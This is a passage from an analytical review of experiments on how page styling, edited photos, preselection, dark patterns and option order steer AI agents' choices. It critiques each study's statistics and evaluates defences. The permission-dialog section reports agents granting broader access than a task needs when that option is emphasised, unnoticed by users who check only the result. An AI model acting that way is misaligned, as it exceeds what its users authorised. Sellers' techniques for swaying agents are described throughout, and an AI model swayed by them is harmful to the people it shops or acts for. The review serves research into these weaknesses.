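No hue had a reliable advantage. Green was the best background for both GLM and Qwen, but it did not make the top ten for either of the other agents. In the team's statistical test of each variant, green's effect was not significant (p = 0.11), while orange's was (p = 0.0008), even though orange produced smaller gains for GLM and Qwen. Pink raised clicks for OpenAI's agent and lowered them for UI-TARS.

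Lightness contrast with the page does not explain the results either. Against white, the yellow has a contrast ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, and the purple about 6.3 to 1. If agents clicked on the option with the most lightness contrast, purple should have beaten yellow easily. Saturation might matter more, but the study has no gray background to compare with the vivid ones.

GLM may avoid purple partly because the text is harder to read. Booking's near-black text has a contrast ratio of about 2.8 to 1 on that purple, compared with 6.3 to 1 on the green, and accessibility guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Blurring a whole card also cut click rates sharply in this study, so agents seem to avoid what they cannot read. But GLM mentioned the target almost as often on purple (39% of runs) as on the original page (41%), which suggests it could still read the name.

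Yu and colleagues argue that popular variants work by attracting attention, but this can't explain GLM's clicks on the green item. Their evidence is that agents generally mentioned the target more often when they clicked on it more often. Qwen fits this pattern, as green raised its mention rate from 55% to 70%. With GLM, green nearly tripled clicks, but the mention rate was 40%, slightly below the rate for the original. If both figures cover the same runs, GLM clicked on the green item without mentioning it in at least 37% of runs. Its written reasoning may have left out what influenced the choice, or some clicks may have landed on the item by accident.

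The paper's list of variants leaves out the purple that GLM avoided. It also leaves out the dark blue, a lighter blue and a red that appear in the rankings, as well as a 22-pixel font size and a position called "spotlight". Yu and colleagues' project page also describes a family of combined changes that the paper does not list. The team apparently tested more than 48 variants. I see no sign that these omissions made the main result look stronger. If the average covers only the seven listed colors, it leaves out both GLM's drop on purple and its jump to 66% on red. But because the list is incomplete, readers don't know how many variants the most extreme results came from.

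### Card size, text color and typeface

Enlarging a card from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal size raised the click rate by 12 points, and enlarging it to 1.5 times raised the rate by 20. These figures overstate the effect of enlarging a normal-sized card, because they start from a shrunken one. They also depend heavily on Qwen, which clicked on the target 10% of the time when it was small, 32% at its original size and 68% when it was largest. If the four agents counted equally, Qwen's 58-point rise would contribute more than 14 of the 20 points. UI-TARS clicked on the small card slightly more often than on the original (33% against 26%), and no more often on the largest card than on the small one. When each size was compared with the original, none made a significant difference, although the largest came close (p = 0.08).

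A large card is also easier to click by mistake. At 1.5 times the width and height, it covers 2.25 times the area, and any click inside it counts as a choice. Stray clicks were a concern, since the prompt included a warning in capital letters never to click at the coordinates used for scrolling. Some of the gain from size may therefore come from stray clicks.

Yu and colleagues describe the effects of text color and typeface as minor. That is true on average, but the shifts for individual agents were sometimes as large as those from background color. Setting the target in Arial, one of the most common typefaces on the web, raised GLM's click rate from 28% to 56% and lowered Qwen's from 32% to 10%. Helvetica, which looks almost the same as Arial, raised UI-TARS's rate by 11 percentage points and lowered Qwen's by 21.

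Arial itself is unlikely to explain Qwen's result. These agents may react unpredictably to almost any change in a page, or the click rates on the original pages may have been unrepresentative. Either problem would also affect the color results. GLM's click rate rose to 64% with the typeface Merriweather, about the same as with the orange and yellow backgrounds, so the gains from those backgrounds may have little to do with color. The evidence for a color effect is stronger for OpenAI's agent, because backgrounds took the top six places in its ranking.

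### How precise are the results?

With a click rate of 30% and 50 runs on each side of a comparison, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 points. For one agent on one page, a shift of less than about 18 points could easily be chance. GLM's results for green and purple are too large for that explanation. They are averages over several pages, but even if each rate came from only 50 runs, the rise of 49 points would be more than five standard errors and the fall of 22 about three.

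Smaller results are more doubtful because the study made so many comparisons. Testing 48 variants on five pages with four agents gives up to 960 comparisons (some variants did not apply to some pages). At the usual 5% threshold, up to about 48 of these would look significant even if no variant had any effect. The project page from Yu and colleagues shows a heatmap of p-values for the individual combinations, and some of its most striking cells are probably false positives.

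The comparisons also share baselines, so a single baseline that is too low by chance can produce several positive results. For each agent and page, the team compared every variant with the same set of runs on the original page. If an agent clicked the original laptop in 20% of those runs when its true rate was 30%, every restyled version would appear to gain 10 points even if the restyling had no effect.

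The results for text color hint at a low baseline. One variant, which changes the text to #111111, a near-black, differed significantly from the original (p = 0.024). Yet Amazon's text is already #0f1111, which no person could tell apart from #111111, and the text on Booking and eBay is nearly as dark. The change is more visible on NPR, where the text is dark gray, so the color may have had a small real effect, but a low baseline seems at least as likely. As evidence against a low baseline, two variants that should have changed nothing did not differ significantly from the original. One showed a card at 1.0 times its normal size, and the other moved the target to first place, where it already was.

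Despite these problems, the overall average effect of background color is well above zero. It is based on 140 click rates (seven colors, five pages, four agents) and 20 baselines. If every rate is near 30% and comes from 50 runs, the baselines contribute a standard error of about 1.4 points and the colored versions about 0.5, for a total of roughly 1.5. That puts the average effect between about 9 and 15 points.

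This margin applies only to these four agents and five target items. If the true effect of color varies from page to page with a standard deviation of 10 points, five pages give an estimate of the average effect across all such pages with a margin of about 12 points either way, which is as large as the effect itself. The agents are also a narrow sample, because three have 7 to 9 billion parameters and much stronger models have replaced all four since the experiment.

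### Photos edited to win comparisons

An option's photo offers more room for persuasion than its background. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) tested how far edited photos could shift the choices of nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 100 images for each of four tasks: buying a product, finding a house, hiring a candidate and booking a hotel.

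The researchers first asked an image-editing model to make the subject of each image more appealing while keeping it recognizably the same, then improved the edit over many rounds. In the most successful of their three methods, two edited versions of a photo compete, and three AI judges vote on them. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and its vote counts only if it picks the same photo both times. A language model uses the judges' comments to write several new editing instructions for the losing photo, and the best result enters the next round. The process stops when the votes are close to even, after about 17 rounds on average.

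The team then showed the nine models pairs of photos drawn from the original, first-edit and optimized versions. The first edit raised an image's chance of being chosen by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points over the original. Optimizing with the two better methods often added another 10 to 30 points. All the judges used in the search ran on Gemini 3 Flash, but the edits also influenced models from other companies, so their effect was not limited to that model.

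People responded in much the same way. In online experiments, 154 participants chose the original photos about 30% of the time and the optimized ones 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the method. A hotel could therefore gain from such edits even if no customer used an agent.

How to interpret these numbers depends partly on what the edits changed. Cherep and colleagues used language models to describe the differences between the original and optimized images and group them into themes. The edits added velvet armchairs, marble tables, indoor trees and smartly dressed staff to hotels. They gave houses twilight skies, pools and fire pits, and removed power lines. They put job candidates in offices and replaced their casual clothes with suits. Some products appeared in furnished rooms, and a wallet might be open to show the cash inside.

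Most of these cues change what the option appears to offer as well as how it looks. A photo edited to add a pool is misleading, but a buyer who wants a pool would be right to prefer the house it shows, and a model that chooses that house is responding to apparent facts about it. The paper acknowledges that the line between presentation and substance can be fuzzy, and that added amenities may rationally make an option more attractive. Warmer lighting is closer to a pure presentation cue like the orange hotel card, but the main results do not separate its effect from that of the armchairs.

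Because of its optimization, *Visual Persuasion* also gives a good idea of what a determined seller could achieve, but not of the effects of ordinary design choices, such as a site's use of orange cards. Suppose that 50 arbitrary restylings of a hotel photo have effects on bookings that average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 50 would still raise bookings by about 11 points. A hotel could get that gain by searching for the best restyling, but on average it would gain nothing if it chose its styling for other reasons.

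A seller may not need to run the search. The team condensed the themes into a single written instruction and applied it in one step. On the original images, the resulting edits came close to the optimized versions for hotels and houses and slightly beat them for job candidates. On new images, the instruction did better than a simple request for a more appealing picture in every task except products. It did better there only after the team wrote separate instructions for each product category, when models chose the edited products 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the simple request.

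Cherep and colleagues also tested a defense they call image normalization. Before the vision-language model chooses, an image-editing model evens out features of the two photos that are irrelevant to the task, such as the background. Three passes brought the choices closer to an even split than one pass did, but the optimized photos kept some of their advantage. Normalization affected people's choices similarly. It also made the models' choices depend more on the order of the photos, perhaps because the photos differed less.

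### Evidence from newer models

Yu and colleagues did not release their full code with the paper, which makes an exact replication harder. The closest test on recent models is *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, November 2026), which includes GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model saw a picture of a shelf with 12 lettered products and named the one it would put in the basket. The models answered without a reasoning step and had no web page to operate, so the study tests visual choice rather than complete agents.

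In one part of the experiment, the researchers changed the look of one product and left the rest of the shelf alone. They gave it a yellow frame, a red corner ribbon with or without the word "SALE", or a pack about 30% larger, and tested each change on 48 shelves. The yellow frame raised the product's share of Qwen3.8-Flash's choices to about 5.5 times its usual level (a log ratio of 1.71, corrected for the model's preferences for certain letters and positions). With the same model, the larger pack raised the share to about 1.4 times its usual level. For GPT-6 Luna, the "SALE" ribbon raised it to about 2.4 times.

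The frame is the only cue that clearly changes just the presentation, since "SALE" is a claim about the price and a bigger pack suggests more of the product. The estimates are also rough, particularly for models that give a single answer per shelf. If all 12 products were equally likely to be picked, a plain one would be chosen about four times in 48, so a few extra choices can double its share. Still, the frame result makes it hard to argue that only older models respond to styling.

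Two other findings from Kim and colleagues suggest limits to the effect of styling. When the prompt described a need that only one product met, such as something to check for a fever, the three models chose the right product on 90% to 96% of shelves. The researchers did not test these prompts with the frames and ribbons, but styling has less room to matter when one option is plainly right. In a separate simulation of a whole store, promoted products had both a ribbon in the picture and a notice in the text that the model received, and the text drove the increase in purchases.

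Gao's experiments come closest to a null result, but they measured whether agents completed tasks. In one experiment, the styling of controls ranged from misleading, through neutral, to strongly supportive of what each control did. Completion stayed between 98.7% and 99.8%, with no steady improvement as the cues got stronger. The agent also received a list of the available targets along with the marked screenshot, so it had little need for visual cues. This result doesn't contradict the findings on choice, because an agent can operate every button correctly and still favor an option because of its color.

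*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested two product cards side by side in one screenshot, one with an ordinary photo and one with an optimized photo. When the model rated the photos one at a time, it rated the optimized one slightly more premium. In the side-by-side test, it almost always chose the first card. Swapping the cards then gives each photo a win rate of 50% even if the model prefers one, so the test can't show whether the photo affects the choice. The paper explicitly avoids calling this result evidence of no effect, and suggests asking the model to value each product separately or to compare the images without the rest of the card.

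## Do highlighted or preselected options steer agents?

Visual emphasis can change what an agent agrees to, even when the wording of the options stays the same. In the closest test so far, emphasizing the excessive option in a permission dialog lowered three agents' rates of correct choices by 24 to 52 percentage points. Emphasizing the option to refuse access had little effect on two of the three. Preselected options have steered agents in several studies, but preselection changes more than the look of a page. Some other seemingly relevant experiments tested a product claim or a lower price for information, not visual emphasis.

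### A test with permission dialogs

Yu and colleagues varied background color and card size on pages where the best choice was a matter of judgment. A permission dialog usually has a correct answer, which makes it easier to tell when visual emphasis does harm. Wang and colleagues built web pages where an agent has to respond to a permission dialog to finish a user's task. On one page, a ride-hailing app needs the user's pickup location, and the agent can share it for this request only, grant broader access, or refuse. The first option is correct because it grants the least access that lets the task succeed. Refusing blocks the task. An agent that grants broader access can still book the ride, so a user who checks only the booking wouldn't notice the extra access.

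Four other scenarios work the same way: choosing a photo, uploading a file, pasting text from the clipboard into a document, and entering a payment password at a checkout. Each scenario has ten layouts, which differ in the style, position and size of the panel, so there are 50 pages per condition. In the neutral control, the options look alike and none is selected. In the other conditions, the page emphasizes one option, preselects it, or does both. The favored option can be the minimum permission, the excessive one or the refusal.

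The agents received a screenshot with numbered controls and replied with the number of the control to click. They ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B (an older open model), Qwen3.5-9B (a newer but smaller open model), and GPT-6 Luna (a commercial model from OpenAI). The table gives the share of pages on which each agent chose the minimum permission.

| Cue | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
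| None (neutral control) | 82% | 72% | 88% |
| Minimum emphasized | 86% | 98% | 94% |
| Minimum preselected | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum emphasized and preselected | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Excessive emphasized | 40% | 20% | 64% |
| Excessive preselected | 38% | 12% | 46% |
| Excessive emphasized and preselected | 26% | 12% | 40% |
| Refusal emphasized | 86% | 66% | 86% |
| Refusal preselected | 82% | 52% | 90% |
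| Refusal emphasized and preselected | 72% | 46% | 86% |

Emphasizing the excessive option lowered correct choices from 82% to 40% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 72% to 20% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 88% to 64% for GPT-6 Luna. The agents still completed the task on 96% to 100% of these pages, so measuring only task success would not have revealed the drop.

According to the paper's supplement, matched pages have the same layout and permission labels, so a "Recommended" tag, friendlier wording or the order of the options can't explain the drop. But Wang and colleagues describe the emphasis only as "styling or salience" and don't specify a color, border or size. Their results show that some form of visual emphasis steers these agents, without showing which form. The code for the pages is public, so other researchers could vary the styling one feature at a time.

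### How far does the result reach?

Each page was run three times, but the repeat runs seem to have added little information. Every rate for these tasks is a multiple of 2%, as expected from 50 outcomes, while 150 outcomes would usually also produce rates such as 82.7%. With 50 pages on each side of a comparison, the standard error of a difference is 8 or 9 percentage points. The drops for the two Qwen models are about five and six times that standard error, and the drop for GPT-6 Luna is about three times.

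These pages aren't fully independent, since each scenario appears in ten of them. GPT-6 Luna's 24-point drop amounts to 12 pages, so nearly all of it could come from one scenario in which the emphasis worked every time. The larger drops for the Qwen models must involve at least three of the five scenarios. The published tables don't break the results down by scenario.

Emphasis on the excessive option changed the agents' choices more than emphasis on the minimum did. The agents already chose the minimum most of the time, which left little room for improvement. Emphasis on the excessive option cut the odds of a correct choice by a factor of about 7 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 10 for Qwen3.5-9B and 4 for GPT-6 Luna. If emphasis on the minimum raised the odds by the same factor, each agent would choose correctly about 97% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B (98%) and GPT-6 Luna (94%) came close. Qwen2.5-VL-32B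 reached only 86%, so emphasis on the minimum changed its odds less than emphasis on the excessive option did.

Emphasizing refusal had a weak effect, partly because of similar arithmetic. GPT-6 Luna completed the task on every neutral page, so it apparently never refused access there, and very small odds multiplied by 4 are still very small. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also changed little, from 82% to 86% correct. An agent with a user's task to finish has a strong reason not to refuse, but a much weaker reason to choose the minimum option over the excessive one, since both complete the task.

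When the page emphasized refusal, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of correct choices fell by only 6 points, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 92% to 70%. With refusal emphasized, the agent rarely granted too much, as it often had on the neutral pages, and it failed the task far more often. Emphasis seems to have replaced one kind of mistake with another, so the rate of correct choices understates its effect.

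The benchmark also has two scenarios, sharing a file and answering an email with an attachment, in which the agent must choose two permissions correctly. GPT-6 Luna did so on all 20 neutral pages and on all 20 pages that emphasized the excessive options. Its accuracy fell to 90% when the page preselected those options and to 80% when the page both emphasized and preselected them. Emphasis alone therefore had no visible effect on the strongest agent in these scenarios, though a test of 20 pages could easily miss a small effect. Qwen3.5-9B's results don't help show whether emphasis alone matters, because it was correct on only 5% of the neutral pages.

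Preselecting the excessive option steered agents at least as strongly as highlighting it. The difference was 18 points for GPT-6 Luna but only 2 points, or one page, for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Preselection can also change how an agent operates a page. When the minimum was preselected, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ended up with the correct permission 96% of the time but completed the task only 64% of the time, compared with 96% when the minimum was highlighted. The agent may have kept clicking the option that was already selected and never reached the button to continue.

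### Do instructions and checks help?

The basic prompt told the agents to complete the task and didn't mention permissions, so an agent that granted too much had still followed its instructions. Wang and colleagues also ran the pages with a reminder: "Choose only the minimum permission necessary to complete the user's instruction." This is a stricter test of steering because the agent has a stated reason to ignore the emphasis.

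They compared the reminder with several other safeguards. In the self-check, the agent works out what the task requires and then checks that its choice grants no more than that. In the text-only check, the agent copies the options from the screenshot as text and proposes one. A second instance of the model judges the proposal from the instruction and the copied text, without the screenshot. If the two disagree, both reconsider, and if they still disagree, the agent follows the second instance's choice.

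The next table shows correct choices on neutral pages, followed by correct choices on pages that emphasize the excessive option.

| Safeguard | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% → 40% | 72% → 20% | 88% → 64% |
| Reminder to grant the minimum | 100% → 76% | 90% → 52% | 94% → 80% |
| Self-check | 78% → 42% | 82% → 28% | 100% → 100% |
| Text-only check | 100% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

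The reminder reduced the effect of emphasis but didn't remove it. With the reminder, emphasis still lowered the Qwen models' scores by 24 and 38 points and GPT-6 Luna's by 14. Luna's drop amounts to only seven pages, so it is uncertain, but the Qwen models clearly still followed the styling despite an explicit instruction.

The text-only check almost eliminated the effect. For Qwen3.5-9B, it used about 14% more tokens (the chunks of text that models process) than the agent working alone. Hiding the styling from the second model may not fully explain the improvement, because the check also raised correct choices to 100% on neutral pages, which had no emphasis to hide. The explicit request for the minimum permission and the second opinion could also have helped. GPT-6 Luna got the same perfect score with the self-check, even though it could still see the screenshot. To isolate the effect of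 hiding the styling, researchers would have to run the second model with and without the screenshot and keep everything else the same.

A second opinion isn't enough by itself. Another verifier derived a policy from the user's instruction, without seeing the options on the page, and blocked any choice that seemed to violate it. With Qwen3.5-9B, correct choices rose from 20% to 86% when the page emphasized the excessive option, but fell from 72% to 38% on neutral pages, apparently because the verifier blocked many good choices too. When Wang and colleagues gave it the copied options and let it recommend one, average correct choices across all eleven benchmark conditions rose from 56% to 88%.

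### Preselected groceries and satisfied customers

Halimeh and colleagues tested preselection with much larger samples and more capable models. They adapted their simulated grocery store, which has counterbalanced pairs of products, from an experiment on human shoppers. A user tells the agent that friends are coming for a meal and asks it to select its "preferred product in each category" (tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee, milk and pasta). In one condition, the store preselects one product in each pair. In another, it presents one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The control has neither cue. The agent can change its selections on a summary page before confirming.

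The experiment used 3,600 agents on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning turned off and half with high reasoning effort. Each agent chose six products, for a total of 21,600 choices. Against a baseline of about 50%, agents chose the preselected product an estimated 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning effort. They chose the product with the satisfaction claim an estimated 96% and 98% of the time, respectively.

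So high reasoning effort weakened the default and slightly strengthened the claim. Halimeh and colleagues explain this by analogy with theories of human thought that distinguish quick, automatic judgment from slower reflection. On this account, a default works best on an agent that doesn't reflect, while a claim has to be considered before it can persuade. But the six models differ so much in how they respond to defaults that the average is a poor guide to any one of them:

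| Model | Kept the default, no reasoning | Kept the default, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |

A simple average of these rates falls from about 90% to 81%. The published overall figures show a smaller drop, from 92% to 86%, because they describe a typical agent in a statistical model and are not raw averages. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for nearly two thirds of the drop in the simple average. With high reasoning effort, it kept the default about as often as chance would predict. The average drop for the other five models is only about 4 points. In this experiment, reasoning eliminated the default's effect for Gemini, partly reduced it for GPT-5.4, and hardly reduced it for either Claude model.

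The increase in the satisfaction claim's effect is even less general. It came mainly from GPT-5.4-mini, which went from following the claim 91% of the time to 99%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 97% to nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the claim in both settings, so reasoning could not increase its rate. GPT-5.4 was close to 100% in both settings and became very slightly less likely to follow the claim with reasoning.

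Both cues involve more than appearance. When one product is preselected, choosing the other takes an extra click, and the agent may read the preselection as a recommendation. The preselected product usually also looks different, with a tick or a colored border, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that look from the effect of the selection itself. The agents ran on Browser Use, so they could also learn from the page's code which product was selected.

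The satisfaction claim is an informative cue, like a "Recommended" badge, and following it is a sensible way to choose between two bunches of bananas. A rate of 96% to 98% shows that agents give such claims great weight when they have little other information. Halimeh and colleagues mention visual highlighting as a typical nudge but didn't test it, so their result doesn't show whether agents would follow a colored border around the same bananas.

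### A study in which "highlighting" was a discount

Another experiment has a condition called "information highlighting", but it does not provide evidence about visual emphasis. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026, PNAS) adapted a game that psychologists had previously played with people. The player sees a table whose rows are prizes, each worth a stated number of points, and whose columns are baskets. Each cell hides how many of that row's prize are in that column's basket. The player can reveal cells one at a time, losing points for each, and then chooses a basket. The score is the total value of the prizes in that basket minus the points lost by revealing cells.

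"Highlighting" meant that revealing a cell in one randomly chosen row used 1 point, compared with 3 points in the other rows. The models saw no colors because they received the table as text, with question marks for the hidden cells. They called functions to reveal a cell or select a basket. In an earlier version of the paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) explain that they used text instead of images because the task has no important visual details.

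The game had no highlighted buttons. Highlighting made a row of prize values cheaper to reveal, and the row covered all the baskets, so the discount didn't favor any basket over the others. A news article, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), introduces nudges with the example of "a highlighted button" and later reports what happened when "researchers highlighted suboptimal choices". The article does explain the discount, but a reader who misses that sentence could easily conclude that agents click highlighted buttons more often than people do.

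Cherep and colleagues measured how often people and models made their first reveal in the discounted row. When that row held the most valuable prize, people started there 94% of the time. When it didn't, people started there 57% of the time, while eight of the fourteen models did so 83% to 100% of the time. These included GPT-4o (83%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (86%), GPT-5 Mini (95%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (100%). The rates for o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from the human rate. Two older models instead largely ignored the discount, even when it was on the best row. GPT-3.5 Turbo started there 24% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 1%.

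Even as a test of how agents respond to prices, this result is hard to interpret. Suppose the three prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points, and the discount is on the 13-point row. The study classes that row as suboptimal because the 16-point row provides the most information. But a cell in the 13-point row can change a basket's value by about four fifths as much as a cell in the 16-point row, at a third of the price, so starting there may well be a good decision. If the discount were on the 1-point row, starting there would be nearly a waste. The published rates combine both cases, so a model that follows the discount more often than people do may be following it when it is a poor choice, when it is a sensible saving, or both.

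The measure also needs a comparison with games that have no discount. In the 2025 version, people started in the relevant row 58% of the time without the discount and 81% with it. The 58% is puzzling. If the row were chosen at random from three, people would start there a third of the time whatever their strategy, so the control games may have defined the row differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro (98%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (93%) and o3-mini (88%) started in the discounted row more often than people did, but most of the other models did so less often. These results support "hypersensitivity" less strongly than the results for suboptimal rows alone.

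The game's other nudges are closer to preselection and recommendation. In some games, the player could accept a default basket at the start or decline it and keep playing. People chose that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% in games without the offer. Several models accepted it 99% or 100% of the time. Accepting was often a good decision, because the default was the basket with the most prizes in total. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points with a default, and nearly all the models scored 175 to 179.

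Suggestions test uncritical compliance better, because the game picked the suggested basket at random. People chose a basket suggested at the start 35% of the time, and eight of the models did so significantly more often. The exceptions again included GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest reasoning models in the study.

More reasoning effort reduced compliance here too. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at minimal effort, its lowest setting. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all accepted it less often than people did. In the default games, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. Effort affected responses to the discount less consistently. More effort made GPT-5 less likely to start in a suboptimal row but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to.

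In both studies, more reasoning tended to weaken the effect of defaults, but its effect on advice differed. It made agents less likely to take a random suggestion in the basket game and, on average, slightly more likely to follow a satisfaction claim in the grocery store. One possible explanation is that agents could check a suggestion in the game by revealing more cells, but couldn't check the claim in the grocery store. If so, the effect of reasoning may depend on whether an agent has other information to weigh against the cue. Neither study tested how reasoning affects the response to a purely visual highlight, and the permission-dialog experiment didn't vary reasoning effort.

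Cherep and colleagues say their game is stylized and can't establish how large such effects would be in realistic settings. Their shopping experiments also relied on text, and they treat the visual domain as a separate question on the project page for those experiments.

### Deceptive interfaces

Research on dark patterns covers many pages with misleading buttons and boxes, but most of its headline results can't be traced to visual emphasis. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks, 600 generated and 100 from real websites. The dark patterns steered agents to the bad outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. The 70% figure pools six categories of dark pattern, so we can't tell from it how agents would respond to a brighter button with honest wording.

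Some researchers separate visual tricks from verbal ones. *SusBench*, for example, has separate categories for confusing wording, guilt-inducing language, and "false hierarchy". But false hierarchy covers both visual prominence and the order of the elements, so a result for this category couldn't show which of the two an agent had followed.

The clearest separate result on visual hierarchy shows no steering. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one website for each of 16 dark patterns and tested six agents on them. Four were general-purpose models running on Browser Use, and the others were OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent. On the site that used visual structure or order to push one option, all six agents chose something else. So did 90.9% of the people who did the task alone, which would be 10 out of 11.

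This is weak evidence against the effect that Wang and colleagues found. If each agent had a 30% chance of following the emphasis, all six would still avoid it about 12% of the time. The study had no version of the site without the emphasis, so it had no baseline. One of the Browser Use agents ran on DeepSeek V3, a text-only model that couldn't have seen any styling. The agents' written reasoning also suggests that they often avoided dark patterns by accident, because they tended to take the first or cheapest option. An agent that always picks the cheapest item would pass this test whenever the site emphasized a more expensive one.

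Preselection had a much stronger effect in the same study. One site had a preticked box for consent to share information, and all four Browser Use agents left it ticked. Only a third of the people who worked alone unticked it. The two agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 noticed the box, and one of them reasoned that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". That agent treated the default as a finished step, so making the box more conspicuous would probably not have helped. Operator and Anthropic's agent did better because they stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

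## Does the order of options change what agents choose?

The order of options changes what many agents choose, and the evidence for this is stronger than for color or highlighting. Researchers have found order effects in screenshots, page code and plain data lists. But the favored position differs between models and can change when a model is updated. The effect seems smaller when agents can open several listings before deciding and have more room to reason.

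### Eight products in a grid

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store in which they controlled everything on the page. The store sold eight kinds of goods, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. For each kind, it showed eight real Amazon listings in a grid of two rows and four columns. An agent got one screenshot of the grid and a prompt asking it to use its best judgment about what would suit a typical person, and then put one product in the cart. The agent couldn't open product pages and didn't need to scroll.

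For each kind of product, the team generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the listings and randomly changing their prices, ratings and review counts in each. The team also randomly added badges to some listings, either "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a scarcity notice such as "Only 3 Remaining". Shuffling made position a presentation-only cue, and varying all these features at once let the team measure the effects of position, badges and price on the same scale.

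To separate these effects, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. It gives product $j$ on page $i$ a score:

$$U_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top} x_{ij} + \sum_{t}\beta_{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{badge}_{ij}=t\} + \beta_{p}\ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{r}\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{n}\ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

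- $U_{ij}$ is the score. The model assumes that the agent picks the product with the highest score on the page.
- $x_{ij}$ records the product's place as four yes-or-no entries: top row, column 1, column 2 and column 3. The bottom row and column 4 are the baseline, so each coefficient in $\beta_{\text{pos}}$ is a place's advantage over those.
- $\mathbf{1}\{\text{badge}_{ij}=t\}$ is 1 if the product has badge $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta_t$ is the effect of that badge.
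- $\beta_p$, $\beta_r$ and $\beta_n$ are the weights on price, rating and number of reviews. The logarithms make a 10% price difference count the same for toothpaste as for washing machines.
- $\theta_j$ is the product's own appeal, including its brand, title and photo.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a random part that covers whatever the other terms leave out.

If $V_{ij}$ is the score without the random part, a standard assumption about how $\varepsilon_{ij}$ varies leads to a simple formula for the chance that the agent chooses product $j$:

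$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

The coefficients work in log-odds, like the 0.41 for the orange hotel card. These are the estimates for position and badges, from nearly 4,000 choices per model:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
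| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| "Only X Remaining" | −0.076 | −0.105 | −0.342 |

All three models preferred the top row. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for the top row was 1.224. If a page showed eight identical products in two rows of four and only the row mattered, each top-row product would have a weight of $e^{1.224}$, or about 3.4, and each bottom-row product would have a weight of 1. The weights would add up to $4 \times 3.4 + 4 \times 1 = 17.6$, so the model would have about a 19% chance of choosing each top-row product ($3.4/17.6$) and about a 6% chance of choosing each bottom-row product ($1/17.6$). Without a position effect, the chance would be 12.5% for every product.

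The effect of column position differed by model. With the column coefficients included, the formula predicts that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left corner 37% of the time among identical products, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude was most likely to choose the second column of the top row (27%), and Gemini the third (20%). A seller who paid for the top-left corner would triple its share of GPT-4.1's choices but gain almost nothing with the other two models.

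The calculation may badly underestimate the effect of position when products are identical. Allouah and colleagues ran a separate test with eight listings that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 higher. Ignoring position, the fitted model predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the better-rated listing about 19% of the time. Claude actually chose it 71% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it every time. These agents seem to respond much more strongly to a difference than the coefficients imply when it is the only one between the options, and the same could be true of position.

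### How does position compare with badges and ratings?

The "Overall Pick" label made every model more likely to choose a product. If an agent chose a listing 10% of the time without the label, adding it would raise that rate to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would instead lower the rate to between 8% and 9%. The scarcity notice had a clear effect only on Gemini, which became less likely to buy.

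Placement in the top row had a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 than the store's "Overall Pick" endorsement. This is surprising, since an agent could reasonably trust the endorsement. The endorsement had the larger effect only on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

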